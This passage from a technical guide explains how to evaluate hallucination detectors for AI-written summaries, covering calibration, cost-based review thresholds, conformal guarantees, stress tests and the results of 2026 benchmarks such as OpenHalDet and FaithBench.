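A detector can have a low ECE and still be unable to find errors. If 5% of summaries were faulty, a detector that gave every summary a 5% risk would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.08, but an AUROC of only 0.53. Another score based on agreement between samples had a worse ECE, 0.37, but a better AUROC, 0.64.

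If the predicted risks are too high or too low, the builder can fit a second logistic model on fresh labelled data, with the first model's output as its only feature. Calibration matters most near the threshold, where there may be few labels. If 5 of 50 summaries in a bin are faulty, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

### Setting a threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on what reviews and missed errors cost. Suppose a review costs $5, a missed error costs $100 and reviewers catch every error they look for. Reviewing a summary with risk p saves $100 × p on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above 5%. In general,

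threshold = cost of a review / (cost of a missed error × share of errors that reviewers catch)

If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.25%. When errors differ in severity, the calculation uses the expected harm from the previous section instead of the risk multiplied by a single cost.

This rule needs calibrated risks. With a raw uncertainty score, the builder can try every threshold on labelled data and choose the one with the smallest total loss. The builder should then test that threshold on separate labelled data, because it will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

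The table shows the total costs for the 1,000 summaries, again assuming that reviewers catch every error.

| Cost of a missed error | Review nothing | Review the 225 flags | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $500 | $1,275 | $5,000 |
| $100 | $5,000 | $2,625 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | $50,000 | $16,125 | $5,000 |

The detector saves money only in the middle row. When errors are cheap, the false alarms cost more than the detector saves by catching errors, and when errors are very expensive, missing 15 of them costs more than reviewing everything. A different threshold might do better in either case, but every test should compare the detector with reviewing nothing and reviewing everything.

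Thresholds also transfer badly between kinds of text. Cherif set thresholds on TruthfulQA, where 93% of the answers were wrong, and applied them to a set of school science questions, where 2.5% were wrong. The F1 score averaged 0.06. On a set of Google queries with 74% wrong answers, it averaged 0.82, which is below the 0.85 that flagging every answer would have scored.

### What conformal methods guarantee

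*Conformal methods* choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a builder wants to miss at most a share α of faulty summaries. The builder collects n faulty summaries that were not used to fit the detector and sorts them by score. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and the detector flags every summary that scores at or above it.

With 50 faulty summaries and α = 0.1, k is 5. A new faulty summary is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 5/51, or about 9.8%. This bound holds for any score, even an uncalibrated one.

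The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the new faulty summaries come from the same source as the old ones. A new model, prompt or type of document can break the second assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average miss rate over many possible calibration sets. With 50 faulty summaries, the actual miss rate for a particular threshold will typically differ from 9.8% by about four percentage points. The rate is also averaged over all faulty summaries, so the detector may miss far more than 10% of faulty medical summaries, for example.

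Strict targets require many labels. To miss at most 1% of faulty summaries, the builder needs at least 99 faulty examples, which means labelling about 2,000 summaries if 5% are faulty. With fewer than 99 faulty examples, k is 0 and the method can meet the target only by flagging every summary.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms either. Suppose 20% of faulty summaries have a score of 0 because the model repeats the same error in every sample. With a target of 10%, the fifth-lowest of 50 scores will almost certainly be 0. The detector will then meet the target by flagging every summary, which makes it useless.

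A similar procedure can filter claims. For each labelled summary, the builder records the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims, or infinity if there are none. The builder then sets the threshold by the same rule and deletes every claim that scores at or above it. At most a share α of new summaries will still contain a false claim, but the filter may have to delete many true claims to achieve this.

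### Tests for length, added detail and repeated errors

An overall result can hide weaknesses, so a sound test should also examine specific cases.

To check for length effects, the builder divides the summaries into bands of similar length and computes the AUROC within each. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5 within the bands, the detector was mostly measuring length. This check needs more data than the overall test. With 50 faulty summaries out of 1,000, an AUROC of 0.7 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. If those summaries are split into five equal bands with 10 faulty summaries each, the margin within each band is about ±0.19.

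The second test inserts true sentences into summaries, as described earlier. The builder adds one true detail to each correct summary and counts how many cross the threshold as a result. If the detector flags 20% before the change and 35% after, the added details caused false alarms in another 15% of the summaries. The details should come from other samples by the same model, so that they are ones the model would include.

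Inserting false details is useful as a comparison, but it makes the detector look better than it is at catching the model's own errors. The model's samples will probably contradict a date that someone changed by hand, but they would be less likely to contradict a wrong date that the model produced itself.

The third test needs errors that the model repeats. To find them, the builder can draw fifteen samples for each source, as Tan and colleagues did for questions, and have people check claims on which all the samples agree. Recall on these errors should be reported separately, because overall recall can be high even when the detector misses most of them. For example, a detector that catches 33 of 40 errors that change between samples but only 2 of 10 that repeat would have an overall recall of 70% and a recall of 20% on the repeated errors.

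Errors in unflagged summaries are easy to overlook if people label only the flagged ones. In the running example, the 775 unflagged summaries contain 15 errors, so checking 100 of them at random would find about two. Estimating recall reliably therefore requires checking many unflagged summaries.

### What the unified benchmarks of 2026 found

Many studies test each detector with its own models, prompts and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead ran 16 detectors on the same outputs from 17 datasets. Its four main models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the detectors that compare samples used five samples per input. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models. XSum is a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Perplexity is based on the average token probability of a single output.

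| Detector | Question answering | RAGTruth | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.60–0.71 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.52–0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Probe on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.70–0.78 | 0.57–0.67 |

On summaries, semantic entropy was barely better than chance. SelfCheckGPT did better, perhaps because it scores the actual output instead of the spread of all the samples. Every detector in the table did worse on summaries than on questions, or about the same. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, beat semantic entropy on all three types of task.

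The labels may explain part of the weakness on summaries. GPT-4o-mini labeled each output by comparing it with reference answers, under instructions to accept outputs that matched one of them. It could therefore have marked a faithful summary wrong for selecting different facts than the reference did.

None of the several hundred AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, although many are barely above it. With so many weak detectors, some should have fallen below 0.50 by chance. The evaluation may have reversed scores that pointed the wrong way. If so, the 0.52 to 0.56 for semantic entropy could include cases where more disagreement meant fewer errors, as Agnimo and colleagues found on RAGTruth.

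Cherif discloses that he reversed the semantic entropy scores, computed from five samples, because they tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The reversed scores gave a pooled AUROC of 0.53, so the original scores would have given 0.47. With 600 answers, that is close enough to 0.5 to be chance. The better direction also differed between datasets. On TruthfulQA, the reversed scores gave an AUROC of 0.45, so the original direction worked slightly better.

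In Cherif's study, comparing samples worked best on the school science questions, with an AUROC of 0.93, but only five of those 200 answers were wrong. The pooled results are also hard to interpret because error rates ranged from 2.5% to 93% across datasets, so a detector can raise its score by telling the datasets apart.

Methods that check a summary against its source also perform poorly on difficult cases. The best detector on *FaithBench*, RAGAS with GPT-4o, reached a *balanced accuracy* of 62%, while guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the faulty summaries classified correctly and the acceptable summaries classified correctly. TruLens came third with 61%. Both RAGAS and TruLens split summaries into smaller statements before checking them.

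Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faulty, one of them must be wrong, so this selection lowers the detectors' measured accuracy. A builder can learn a lot from such hard cases but should keep them separate from a random sample, because only the random sample shows what precision to expect in use.
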